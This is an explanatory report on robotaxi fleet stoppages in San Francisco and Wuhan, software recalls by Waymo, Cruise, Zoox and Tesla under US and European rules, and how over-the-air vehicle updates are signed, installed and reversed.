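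Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there the reason for the dark lights and reduces their requests for help. Chinmay Jain, a product director at the company, said that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

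Sending cars a blackout notice is the most effective remedy in the queue model. If each car needs help every 30 minutes instead of every 3, the same 20 people can serve all 800. However, the notice helps only with dark traffic lights. An earthquake could fill the streets with rubble and detouring traffic, and cars would still need help with those. The notice also has to reach the cars over a network that the same outage may have damaged. More staff would help with any surge, but Waymo would not tell the supervisors when it would increase capacity or how many remote staff it has per car.

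Waymo apologised for its poor communication with the city. It promised more training for the people who answer its emergency hotline and, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, a line that stays open during large events. Between about 3 and 8 pm, city dispatchers had called the hotline 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold, including 53 minutes on a single call.

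### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

At about 9 pm, police in Wuhan began receiving reports of stopped robotaxis. The cars belonged to Baidu's Apollo Go service, and some had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times. A screen in one car displayed a message that the driving system had malfunctioned and that staff should arrive in five minutes. Nobody came, and the passenger eventually got out on their own.

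Others had more trouble. One passenger said the system hung up each time he pressed the emergency button and that he called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技. Another was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours until traffic police came. Several drivers rear-ended stopped robotaxis, though the police reported no injuries.

Estimates of the number of Baidu robotaxis that stopped in Wuhan range from 80 to more than 100. The police did not explain the "system malfunction" they reported, and the investigation was still open the next day, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. A July article by 凤凰网科技 says the cars stopped in place because they lost their connection to the backend, but it cites no investigator or official document for this, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

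It is unclear why only part of Baidu's Wuhan fleet stopped. The Los Angeles Times put the fleet at "hundreds" of cars, while Singh put it at more than 1,000 in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. If the whole fleet had lost its connection and followed the same rule, every car on the road should have stopped. Most of the fleet may have been parked at that hour, or the fault may have affected only part of the backend. The answer matters for prevention because an operator can limit this kind of failure to some of its cars by splitting its backend into independent parts.

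Recovery took far longer than in San Francisco. Baidu's customer service confirmed on 1 April that the company had suspended rides throughout Wuhan, and in July most of the cars were still under covers in remote car parks. By 3 August passengers could book rides again in three districts.

The outage also affected Baidu's competitors. China stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand to new cities, even if their own cars had not stopped. Existing services could continue, and Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide said theirs were operating normally. In April three government agencies also met officials from cities with robotaxis or trials and called on local governments to review their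 own safety monitoring. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that authorisations were in force again by 23 July, so the freeze lasted about three months.

### Whether stopping is the safe choice

Engineers commonly treat a stopped car as the safe fallback. Spencer Penn, a former product manager at Waymo, defended the cars in San Francisco this way, saying it would be worse for vehicles to "continue to drive aimlessly and cause damage". This is usually right for a single car, because misjudging a dark junction can kill someone, while waiting two minutes for an answer mostly just delays the drivers behind it.

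The comparison changes when hundreds of cars wait at once. The risk of a crash grows roughly in proportion to the number of crossings, but obstruction can grow faster than the number of stopped cars. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who founded iRobot, told Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell that drivers will go around one stalled Waymo, but a few of them stacked up look dangerous and people start calling the city. Once a junction is blocked, buses and ambulances have to wait too, even if the rest of their route is clear.

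Whether the cars should have kept going depends mainly on how dangerous an unconfirmed crossing is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in 100,000 such crossings ends in a crash. Then 7,000 crossings would lead to 0.07 crashes on average, or one crash in about 14 blackouts of this size. Most people would accept that risk to avoid a 40-minute ambulance delay in every blackout. If the rate were one in 1,000, there would be an average of seven crashes per blackout, and waiting would be much better. Waymo has not published the real rate. It has decided to let cars cross dark junctions with fewer confirmations, which implies that it now considers the risk low, at least when a car has information about the blackout.

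William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, thinks the cars could have avoided the traffic jams by proceeding without human confirmation. He may be right about the jams, but his argument holds only if the confirmations prevented few crashes. Waymo told the supervisors that its cars have 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers in San Francisco. But crash statistics don't include a patient who waits 40 minutes for an ambulance, so they overstate the net benefit of a policy that prevents collisions by making cars wait.

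Whether the cars in Wuhan should have stopped where they did depends on the cause, which is disputed. If they had lost only their connection, driving to the next exit would have been safer than stopping in the middle lane of a ring road. If the driving software had failed, they may have had no better option. Passengers could open the doors, but getting out meant walking through fast traffic, and staying inside meant that another driver might hit the stationary car. Waymo tells riders to stay seated with their belts on if a car cannot proceed, but allows them to leave if they judge it better. That advice is reasonable on a city street but much less helpful on an elevated road.

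An operator can avoid much of this dilemma by acting before the cars get stuck. If Waymo had suspended its service at 3 pm, as Koopman's advice suggests, its cars could have returned to their depots before the queue formed. That would have made it harder for people to travel, because the blackout also forced the regional train system and Muni's light rail to cut their services. But having to look for another ride is a smaller harm than a blocked ambulance.

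### Stopped cars and emergency services

A disaster that stalls a fleet usually also increases demand for emergency services. On the day of the San Francisco blackout, 911 operators took about 40% more calls than average. Calls to the fire department rose by 58%, partly because people were trapped in lifts. Very few of these calls concerned robotaxis, but a firefighter who is moving a stalled robotaxi can't respond to other emergencies.

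To move a stopped autonomous car, firefighters first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they talk to the company through a speaker and microphone on the outside of the car. If the company's staff can't move the car remotely, they may release it so that a firefighter can drive it away. Each attempt takes time, and the second depends on someone at the company answering.

The city had experienced a smaller version of the problem on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to Waymo's hotline about cars in areas they were supposed to avoid. The dispatchers spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. Six months later, the city again needed a message from the mayor to reach someone quickly. A mayor's personal contacts are a poor substitute for a working hotline, especially in a disaster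 that affects several operators or cities at once.

SFMTA wants the state to require emergency plans from every operator, with stricter requirements for larger fleets. Operators would have to consult local agencies, share data on where and how long cars stall, and rehearse the plans in joint exercises. Koopman has also suggested mock disaster drills at Waymo's test sites. Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's rulemaking needed to address. The company's new alerts may well prevent a repeat of the same stoppage. But the city has a stronger case on the joint exercises, because an operator can test its software alone but can't test a hotline realistically unless dispatchers call it in large numbers.

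Autonomous cars also interfere with emergency crews when no fleet has stopped. First responders had to take physical control of Waymo cars in at least six emergencies up to March 2026, according to a TechCrunch investigation cited in The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*. In late May a Waymo in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building, according to local media reports cited by Carrier Management (2026). Patrick Rabbitt of the San Francisco Fire Department told federal officials that Waymos frequently block access to fire stations. "Their default is to freeze," he said, according to *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*.

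The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, wrote to developers of driverless vehicles on 8 July 2026 about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Some cars had driven into active emergency scenes, others had blocked ambulances and firefighters, and some had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke or traffic cones. NHTSA called the inability to handle such scenes a "functional insufficiency" and said the scenes were not rare edge cases. It told developers to focus on the problem immediately and announced meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

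The letter names no companies and sets no penalties, though NHTSA says it will keep using its enforcement powers. The failures it describes call for opposite responses, because a car about to enter a fire scene needs to stop or turn away, while one already stopped in front of a fire engine needs to move. If developers make their cars stop more readily near flashing lights, they may keep more cars out of emergency scenes but also leave more of them blocking ambulances.

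## Recalling a fleet's software

A software fault that stops a car is still there when the car restarts, and remains until new software removes it. If the fault is a safety defect, US law treats the fix as a recall, the same legal step used for bad brakes, even when the fix is a download. Robotaxi recalls therefore rarely require a visit to a workshop. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, but the fleet kept driving in Atlanta, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

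### The steps of a US recall

Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. NHTSA does not approve driving software before it goes on the road, but it investigates when it suspects a defect. A recall therefore normally begins when a manufacturer decides that its product has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. NHTSA can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses, but most companies act before that happens. They call such recalls "voluntary", although the law requires them to disclose any safety defect they find.

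NHTSA usually applies pressure through an inquiry. On 17 October 2025 it opened a preliminary evaluation of how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, after a media report about one car. According to NHTSA, the car had stopped for a school bus, then driven around the front of the bus and down its left side while students were getting off. Because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week, the investigators thought similar incidents had probably happened before. In December they sent Waymo *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to find out how many there were.

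After deciding that there is a defect, a manufacturer has five working days to send NHTSA a Part 573 report, named after the federal regulation that requires it. The report describes the defect, the events that led to the decision, the number of units and the remedy. NHTSA publishes the report, but the chronology in it is the manufacturer's own account. The date on a published form may be that of a later version. For Waymo's freeway recall, NHTSA dates the company's report 12 June 2026, but a published form is dated 17 June.

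A software recall covers the cars that ran certain versions, whereas a recall for a faulty brake part usually covers the cars built between two dates. Waymo's school-bus recall covered 3,067 cars that could drive without a human and had run a version released on or after 20 August 2025 and before the corrected release of 5 November. Waymo owns all of these cars and can look up the version on each, so it doesn't have to estimate how many are affected. Legally, the recall applied to the driving system rather than the car, so its number, 25E-084, has an E for equipment.

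The manufacturer must then provide the remedy free of charge and normally notify the owners. Waymo and Zoox own their fleets, so they have nobody to notify. A company can file before it has a remedy. When Waymo did so in its 2026 recall over flooded roads, NHTSA's reply included the heading "Remedy Not Supplied" and required an amended report.

If complaints continue after the repair, NHTSA can open a recall query, an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. The manufacturer may then have to recall the same units again.

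### Why the report can come after the repair

Waymo reported a recall on 12 May 2025 for cars that might hit chains and gates across a road. It had repaired every affected car by 26 December 2024, four and a half months earlier, according to Vehicle Safety Recalls, a site that republishes NHTSA data. The fault had led to 16 collisions between 2022 and 2024, none with injuries. A Waymo spokesperson also said that no car on the road had the fault by the time of the recall (KTVU, *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*).

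A company may have to file a recall even after it has repaired the cars, because the duty to report arises when it decides that a safety defect existed. An operator that owns its fleet can send out new software in days, while its safety board may need weeks to decide whether the old behaviour was legally a defect. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*, Zoox released new software on 16 and 17 April 2025 and resumed service, and its safety committee then met on 17 and 23 April and decided to file a recall for the software it had already replaced. Zoox told NHTSA about a similar sequence in May, when it deployed an update on the same day as its committee's last meeting.

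A late report still has some use. It puts the fault and the company's explanation on the public record, so other developers can check their own software for similar faults. It also gives NHTSA a stated remedy to test against later incidents. Without the duty to report, an operator could correct a dangerous fault overnight without anyone outside the company knowing it had existed.

The drawback is that the public may not learn about a fault until after it has been fixed. Waymo filed a recall on 19 November 2026 over intersections where police direct traffic by hand. The recall followed a crash on 8 May, in which a car stopped for an officer, lost sight of him behind passing traffic and rolled forward into another vehicle. Waymo began sending out the correction in mid-September, according to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* on AutoSpies, a car enthusiasts' site, and finished on 6 November,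 according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. In the six months between the crash and the filing, police officers who directed traffic in Waymo's cities had no official notice that a car might stop obeying their signal if it lost sight of them.

### A permit suspension takes cars off the road

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless cars in other states.

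Cruise's driverless cars had already been off the roads for two weeks when Insurance Journal (2023) reported in November that the company was recalling 950 of them "from the roads". NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), dated 7 November, covers only the software that detects collisions. Cruise told NHTSA that this software might make a car pull over after a crash when it should stay where it was, for instance when a pedestrian was lying low in front of it. The fault was easy to overlook because pulling over is a sensible minimal risk condition after most crashes.

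Cruise said in a statement published by Autonomous Vehicle International that it had sent the corrected software to its supervised test cars first. The driverless cars were to receive it before returning to service, according to Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Cruise Llc*. But new software alone could not restore the permits, because the DMV had also objected to what Cruise told it about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, and the driverless service never resumed.

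The table compares Cruise's recall with four later ones. The filing dates are those on the published forms unless the table states otherwise.

| Recall | Defect | Units | Restriction | Remedy installed | Filed | Later incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise 23E-086 | Car may pull over after a crash when it should stay still | 950 | Permits suspended in California; Cruise halted driverless cars elsewhere | Test fleet by November 2023; driverless cars before any return | 7 November 2023 | No driverless service in which to observe any |
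| Waymo 25E-084 | Car may pass a stopped school bus | 3,067 | None | 5–17 November 2025 | 10 December 2025 | Most of the incidents that NHTSA collected came after the remedy |
| Waymo 26E-026 | Car may slow but not stop for a flooded, faster road | 3,791 | From 20 April 2026, by weather and map | Still in development at filing | 6 May 2026 | Cars entered flooded streets in May |
| Waymo 26E-035 | Car may drive at speed into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | No freeways from 19 May 2026 | 16–29 June 2026 | Reported 12 June; form amended 2 July 2026 | More entries into closed lanes in October and November |
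| Zoox 26E-044 | Car may not respond to heavy smoke | 105 | Extra measures to avoid fire scenes | 15 July 2026 | 8 July 2026 | None in Zoox's amended report of 16 July |

Zoox issued its recall after an empty car drove through heavy smoke into a fire scene on 20 June 2026. The scene had no cones around it, and the car braked hard and had to reverse out with remote guidance, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Zoox found no other case like it. It filed on 8 July with the remedy still to come, and a week later told NHTSA that every car in use on public roads had the new software. Zoox's fleet of 105 cars made this a small operation. The Waymo recalls are more informative about large fleets, because the cars kept running in several cities and people kept reporting what the cars did.

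### The school-bus recall

Waymo designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. The new software sometimes treated a car stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved to clear the way while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo gives this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

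The rule about priority vehicles did not cause this behaviour until the August release, when the new predictions triggered it at the wrong moment. This was dangerous because the software ranked getting out of the way above staying still. The remedy reversed that ranking for school buses with active signals. According to Waymo, the sensors worked throughout, so better cameras would not have helped.

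The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then drove on, the first event that Waymo later traced to the fault. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October its Field Safety Committee approved a hotfix, a correction sent outside the normal release schedule. The cars received it in stages between 5 and 17 November, so the last car was corrected eight weeks after the first known event. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after also looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

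Waymo counted twelve police citations resulting from the fault, all for events between 25 September and 14 November. These events happened before or during the software replacement, but Waymo did not say how many of the cars already had the hotfix when they passed a bus. The school districts kept their own counts using cameras on the buses. Atlanta had counted six cases by early December, the latest on 11 November, in the middle of the installation period. Its count goes back to May, and any case before the August release must have had a different cause.

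Only the cases after 17 November bear on the remedy. In a November letter to Waymo, the Austin school district listed 19 violations since the start of the school year. It had 20 by 5 December, and police had issued the 20th citation after Waymo declared the problem fixed, a district employee said in CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. A week later, the Washington Times (2025) reported that school officials knew of at least three violations since the fix. The two reports may count different things, since a violation caught on camera does not always lead to a citation straight away. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that the total had reached 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January.

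One of the January violations followed a wrong answer from a remote agent and was unrelated to the recalled fault. At 7:55 am on 12 January, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt. The NTSB is also investigating a 14 January incident involving a bus on a special-needs route, but its preliminary account gives no cause for it.

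On 12 January the car did what the hotfix was supposed to make it do, until an agent misread a camera image and gave it the wrong answer. Changing the ranking of priorities again would not prevent that kind of mistake. Waymo would need to give its agents better images or training, or add a rule that keeps the car still while its own sensors show a stop arm.

NHTSA opened its recall query into the school-bus remedy in November 2026, almost a year after the last car had received it. Most of the incidents it had collected took place after 17 November 2025 (NHTSA, 2026). The query covers 2,895 cars, and NHTSA is examining whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

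Waymo could also have restricted its service in November 2025. The Austin school district had asked it to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked Waymo on 24 November whether it had done so or planned to. The district was still asking in January. Its proposal would have been expensive because it closed the service for about eight hours of every school day. But Waymo could have kept its cars off just the streets with bus stops during those hours until it had evidence that the hotfix worked. It used this kind of restriction the following spring.

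### Restriction as an interim remedy

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio approached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water and slowed down but still drove in, and the flood swept it away, according to The Washington Times (2026). As with the school buses, the software detected the hazard but responded wrongly.

Waymo had no corrected software to send. On the same day, it narrowed the whole fleet's operational design domain to exclude times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. It did this with weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). All 3,791 cars received the restriction within the day, and the company called it an interim remedy when it filed the recall. This was much faster than the eight weeks in the school-bus case. An operator can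 exclude flood-prone roads without knowing why its software drives into floodwater, as long as it knows roughly where and when floods are likely.

In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The Atlanta pause, over a car that stopped in flood water, came a month after every car in the fleet had received the restriction. The recall covered only faster roads, so the restriction may have been too narrow to cover a flood on a slow city street. If the street was a faster one, the weather controls failed to exclude it in time. Either way, the weakness of a restriction based on predicted risk is that the car keeps its old behaviour wherever the prediction is wrong, and sudden floods are hard to predict street by street.

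A ban on a whole type of road is cruder but easier to enforce, because every car's map shows the freeways. Waymo used one twice in spring 2026. In April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' information about closures. That improvement evidently had not fixed the whole problem, because on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, partly because the software prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and filed a recall with no remedy ready, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

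The cars received new software between 16 and 29 June. It was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car down when it might be inside one. Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, four days before the last car had the update. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a repost on a minor website, dates the return in Phoenix to 29 July. The earlier date may refer to trips without paying passengers.

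The remedy did not end the problem. AutoSpies reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The California DMV responded on 11 November by barring Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, for both testing and passenger service. It cited three cars that entered a construction zone on Highway 101 and another that tried to get past Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic. A department spokesperson dated these events to 5 and 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo then voluntarily stopped driving on freeways in its other markets and filed a new recall, again with no final remedy.

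The DMV can restrict a fleet in this way under rules it adopted in April 2026. Unlike Cruise in 2023, Waymo kept its permits and its service on ordinary streets. That service provides more than half a million trips a week nationwide.

The order also shifts the burden of proof to Waymo. After the school-bus recall, Waymo declared the remedy complete and its cars kept driving while NHTSA gathered evidence that the remedy might have failed. Under the freeway order, the cars stay off freeways until Waymo shows that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. This seems better for a fault that could kill a road worker. It disrupts little of the service when the excluded roads are a small part of it, but would be much harder to justify if the same fault affected every street.

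### Evidence that a remedy worked

Waymo reported that every affected car had the school-bus hotfix by 17 November 2025, and this is probably true. But a completed installation shows only that the cars have the new software, not that they now stop for school buses.

Engineers first need to establish that the new software behaves correctly where the old version failed. They can test both versions on the recorded encounters, either by replaying them in simulation or by staging them on a closed course. If the old software passes the bus and the new one waits, they have probably found the right cause. Waymo told NHTSA that it deployed the hotfix after "successful validation", but gave no number of encounters and no results. Such tests cover only the failures that the engineers know about.

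After that, the evidence has to come from the road, and one week without a violation proves little. If a fault causes two violations a week on average across a fleet, about one week in seven would pass without a violation by chance, even with no repair. Two such weeks in a row would happen by chance only about once in 55 tries. For a fault that appears once a month, an operator would need to wait several months for comparable evidence.

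Judging the school-bus remedy also requires the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, because a fleet meets hardly any school buses in July. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters a week, so the company has at least an approximate count. NHTSA could use that count to compare violation rates before and after the hotfix. Construction zones are harder to assess, because several cars may meet the same confusing row of cones in one night. Seven entries on 18 May are much weaker evidence than seven entries at seven separate sites, and a summer without entries may mean only that no crew set out its cones in that way.

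NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the remedy compares periods of different lengths. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year passed between the remedy and the opening of the query. In that time the fleet grew, and bus drivers and schools were watching for Waymos. The rate of incidents per encounter could therefore have fallen. Even so, the cars kept passing buses in numbers that the remedy was supposed to prevent.

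Waymo's claim that it has received no citations since March suggests that something had improved by the spring, if the police were issuing citations as readily as before. Waymo received 12 citations in the autumn of 2025, about 1.7 a week. At that rate, it would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the start of April and early November 2026. The improvement may have come from later software or better instructions for remote agents, since the violations continued for some time after the hotfix. Citations are also an incomplete measure, and the first event that Waymo traced to the fault did not lead to one.

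The updates may have made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, as Peña said in December. The five other vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January suggest that human drivers set a low standard. But a fleet can break the law less often than people do and still have the defect for which its manufacturer declared a recall. To find out whether the defect remains, investigators have to examine each of the later incidents and sort them by cause, as the NTSB has begun to do.

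They should also check for harm the remedy may cause, such as cars that now stay still when an ambulance needs to get past. The school-bus recall report does not mention such a check.

### Privately owned cars

Tesla's recall of December 2023 covered about two million cars in the United States, most of them privately owned. It concerned Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes but requires the driver's constant attention. NHTSA had investigated crashes in which drivers were not paying attention and thought the system did too little to keep them attentive. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but agreed to a software update that made warnings more prominent and locked drivers out of the system if they repeatedly ignored them.

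In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query because updated cars had kept crashing and its own tests had raised doubts about the changes. The agency noted that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and that a driver could easily reverse that part. Neither problem can arise at Waymo, because the company chooses the settings and passengers can't change them.

Ownership also affects the evidence on whether a recall works. An operator knows which version each of its cars runs and how it behaved on every trip. A manufacturer of private cars has to wait for owners to install the update, and it may learn of a crash only if the car sends data afterwards. Tesla's remedy also depended on drivers responding to warnings, which people can learn to ignore, so engineers could not have established from the software alone whether the recall would prevent crashes. Tesla could not call two million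 cars back to a depot while it found out. It could have switched Autopilot off by software, but owners had bought the cars with that feature.

### Recalls in Europe

In the European Union, an authority approves each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. If a defect appears later, the manufacturer must correct it and inform the authority that granted the approval. National authorities can also order a recall or restrict the vehicles. If a software update changes something that the approval covers, the manufacturer may need the authority's consent before installing the update. A hotfix like Waymo's could therefore take longer to reach European cars, but an outside engineer could examine it first.

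Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a separate authorisation for self-driving vehicles. The government can attach conditions to it and vary, suspend or withdraw it, which resembles the California DMV's power over permits more than a US recall. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find out what went wrong without assigning blame. If the bus incident of 12 January had happened in Britain under this system, an inspector could have examined the software, the remote agent and the company's procedures together.

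## How an over-the-air update is installed and reversed

An over-the-air update delivers new software or data to a unit through a network, without a trip to a workshop. A recall report gives the date by which every car had the new version. The design of the installation process on each car largely determines whether the operator can reverse a bad update.

### One update on one car

Suppose a fleet runs release 41, which misreads a type of temporary traffic light, and engineers have corrected the fault in release 42. The manufacturer's servers first build the new release by turning its source code into an image, one large file that the car's computer can run. Engineers then test the image in simulation, on a workbench with the same computers as the car, and in a few test vehicles.

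Next, the manufacturer signs the image, much as a backend signs a stop command. Its software calculates a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit, and signs that hash. The car can later check the signature with a public key it already holds.

The car downloads the image over a mobile network or the depot's Wi-Fi. A 10-gigabyte image takes a little over an hour at 20 megabits per second. The manufacturer can shorten this by sending only the parts that changed, but such a package works only on a car running the exact version it was made to update. After the download, the car recalculates the hash and checks the signature. A damaged or forged file fails this check, and the car deletes it.

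The car now waits for a safe moment, when it is parked with no passenger inside, has enough battery charge, and nobody should need it for about half an hour.

Many computers have two storage slots, each large enough for a complete copy of the software. If release 41 is running from slot A, the car writes release 42 to slot B. If the power fails halfway through, slot B contains an incomplete copy, but the car can still start from slot A. Writing to the spare slot doesn't disturb the running software, so some designs write the update while the vehicle is in use and wait for a safe moment only to restart.

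When the computer restarts, a small program called the bootloader runs first and chooses a slot. The car has set it to try slot B. Release 42 starts and checks that the cameras and lidar are sending data, the brake and steering computers respond, and the maps load. If everything passes, the software marks slot B as good, and the car keeps release 42 and reports its new version to the backend. If release 42 crashes or doesn't mark the slot within a set time, the bootloader goes back to slot A. It can do this even when the new release fails completely, because it is not part of that release.

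Release 41 remains in slot A until the next update overwrites it. Until then, the operator can reverse the update with a short command and a restart. Returning to release 40 would require another download, which takes more than an hour per car in this example.

The health check finds only faults that appear while the car is parked. A release that misreads traffic lights starts normally, as did the Waymo release that made cars pass stopped school buses. Someone has to notice how the cars are behaving on the road before such a release can be reversed.

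### Why one stolen key should not be enough

A signature protects a car only while the signing key stays secret. A manufacturer can protect the key from theft over the internet by keeping it offline, for instance on a device in a safe. But then someone has to fetch the device for every signature, which is impractical if thousands of cars each need their own instructions. A manufacturer that keeps the key on an internet-connected server can sign at any hour, but anyone who breaks into the server can use the key too. *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017) describes earlier systems as forcing a choice between customising updates for each vehicle and surviving a break-in.

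Uptane, an open standard for securing vehicle updates, uses both offline and online signing keys by splitting the work between two servers. The image repository holds the software, along with signed descriptions of each image. People control it and add to it fairly rarely, so they can keep its keys offline. The director repository issues each car's installation instructions. It runs automatically and signs the instructions on demand, so its keys have to be online.

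The car sends the director a signed list of the software on each of its onboard computers. The director compares the list with its fleet database, selects software images that work together, and signs an instruction for that car. The car's main computer checks this instruction against the signed description in the image repository. It installs the image only if both signatures are valid and the descriptions match.

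| What the attacker has stolen | What the attacker can do | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The director's keys | Tell cars to install genuine images, perhaps in a bad combination | Cannot add new software; cars can reject images that are too old or made for other hardware |
| The image repository's keys | Sign malicious software | The director never tells a car to install it |
| Both sets of keys | Install any software on any car | Nothing in the design |
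| The key of one onboard computer | Send false reports about that computer | Other computers have different keys |

Uptane divides the signing on each server between four roles. The first signs the other roles' keys and can revoke a stolen one. The second signs descriptions of the images, the third signs a list of the descriptions that belong together, and the fourth signs a statement of which list is the latest. Everything they sign has an expiry date. If an attacker tries to block a security fix by repeatedly sending a car old, correctly signed files, the car will reject them once they expire, provided it knows the correct time.

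Small onboard computers may be too slow for the full check, so some may verify only the director's signature. They rely on the main computer to compare the information from both servers before it passes an image on. If an attacker holds the director's keys and controls the main computer, those small computers have little protection.

Uptane doesn't cover malicious code that someone inserted before the manufacturer signed the image. A signature also can't show that the software drives well. A release with a dangerous mistake passes every check in the table because the right people signed it.

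### Where reversal fails

If an update damages the bootloader, which chooses the slot a car starts from, the car may be unable to return to the old version in its other slot. A technician then has to connect a cable to each affected car. Manufacturers therefore try to change the bootloader rarely and keep a spare copy of it.

Some onboard computers have no second slot, and a small brake or door controller may have room for only one version of its software. Uptane lists having too little storage to undo a bad installation as one of the practical obstacles to its design. The main computer can keep a backup image for such a controller, but the controller has to overwrite its own software to restore that image. A power cut during the overwrite may leave the controller with no working version.

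An update can also break the link that the operator needs to reverse it. If release 42 contains a faulty modem driver, for example, the car may still drive normally but be unable to receive a command to return to release 41. Engineers can guard against this by adding contact with the backend to the health check, so that a car reverts by itself if it has no contact for ten minutes after an update. However, a car parked in an underground garage also has no contact, so it will revert even if the release works. If the backend fails while hundreds of cars are updating, they will all revert for the same reason.

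Stored data can make an update hard to reverse. If release 42 converts the car's maps and sensor calibration to a new format, release 41 will start after a rollback but may be unable to read them. A car that can't read its calibration data can misjudge where its cameras point. The safest approach is for release 42 to read both formats but keep writing the old one. Only a later release converts the data, once nobody expects to return to release 41. Keeping a copy of the old data is simpler, but the copy will lack whatever the car recorded after the update.

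Several onboard computers can also end up with versions that don't work together. Suppose release 42 changes the message the driving computer sends to make the brake computer slow the car. Both computers receive the update, but the driving computer fails its health check and reverts. It now sends requests in the old form to brakes that expect the new one. Uptane calls it a mix-and-match attack when someone deliberately installs a combination of genuine images that is not safe. To prevent both accidental and deliberate mismatches, the car should treat the images as one bundle and keep the new versions only if every computer passes its health check. This works only if every computer in the bundle can revert, including those with only one slot.

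### Old versions as a remedy and a risk

To undo an update, an operator needs the cars to accept an older version, but an attacker may want them to do so too. If release 41 closed a security hole in release 40, an attacker who can't forge software could try to make a car install release 40, which still has a genuine signature, and then exploit the hole.

Uptane calls an attacker's attempt to install an older image a rollback attack. It recommends that each image carry a release counter that increases with every version, so that the car can reject any image with a lower number than the one installed. Applied strictly, this rule also stops the operator from returning the car from release 42 to release 41.

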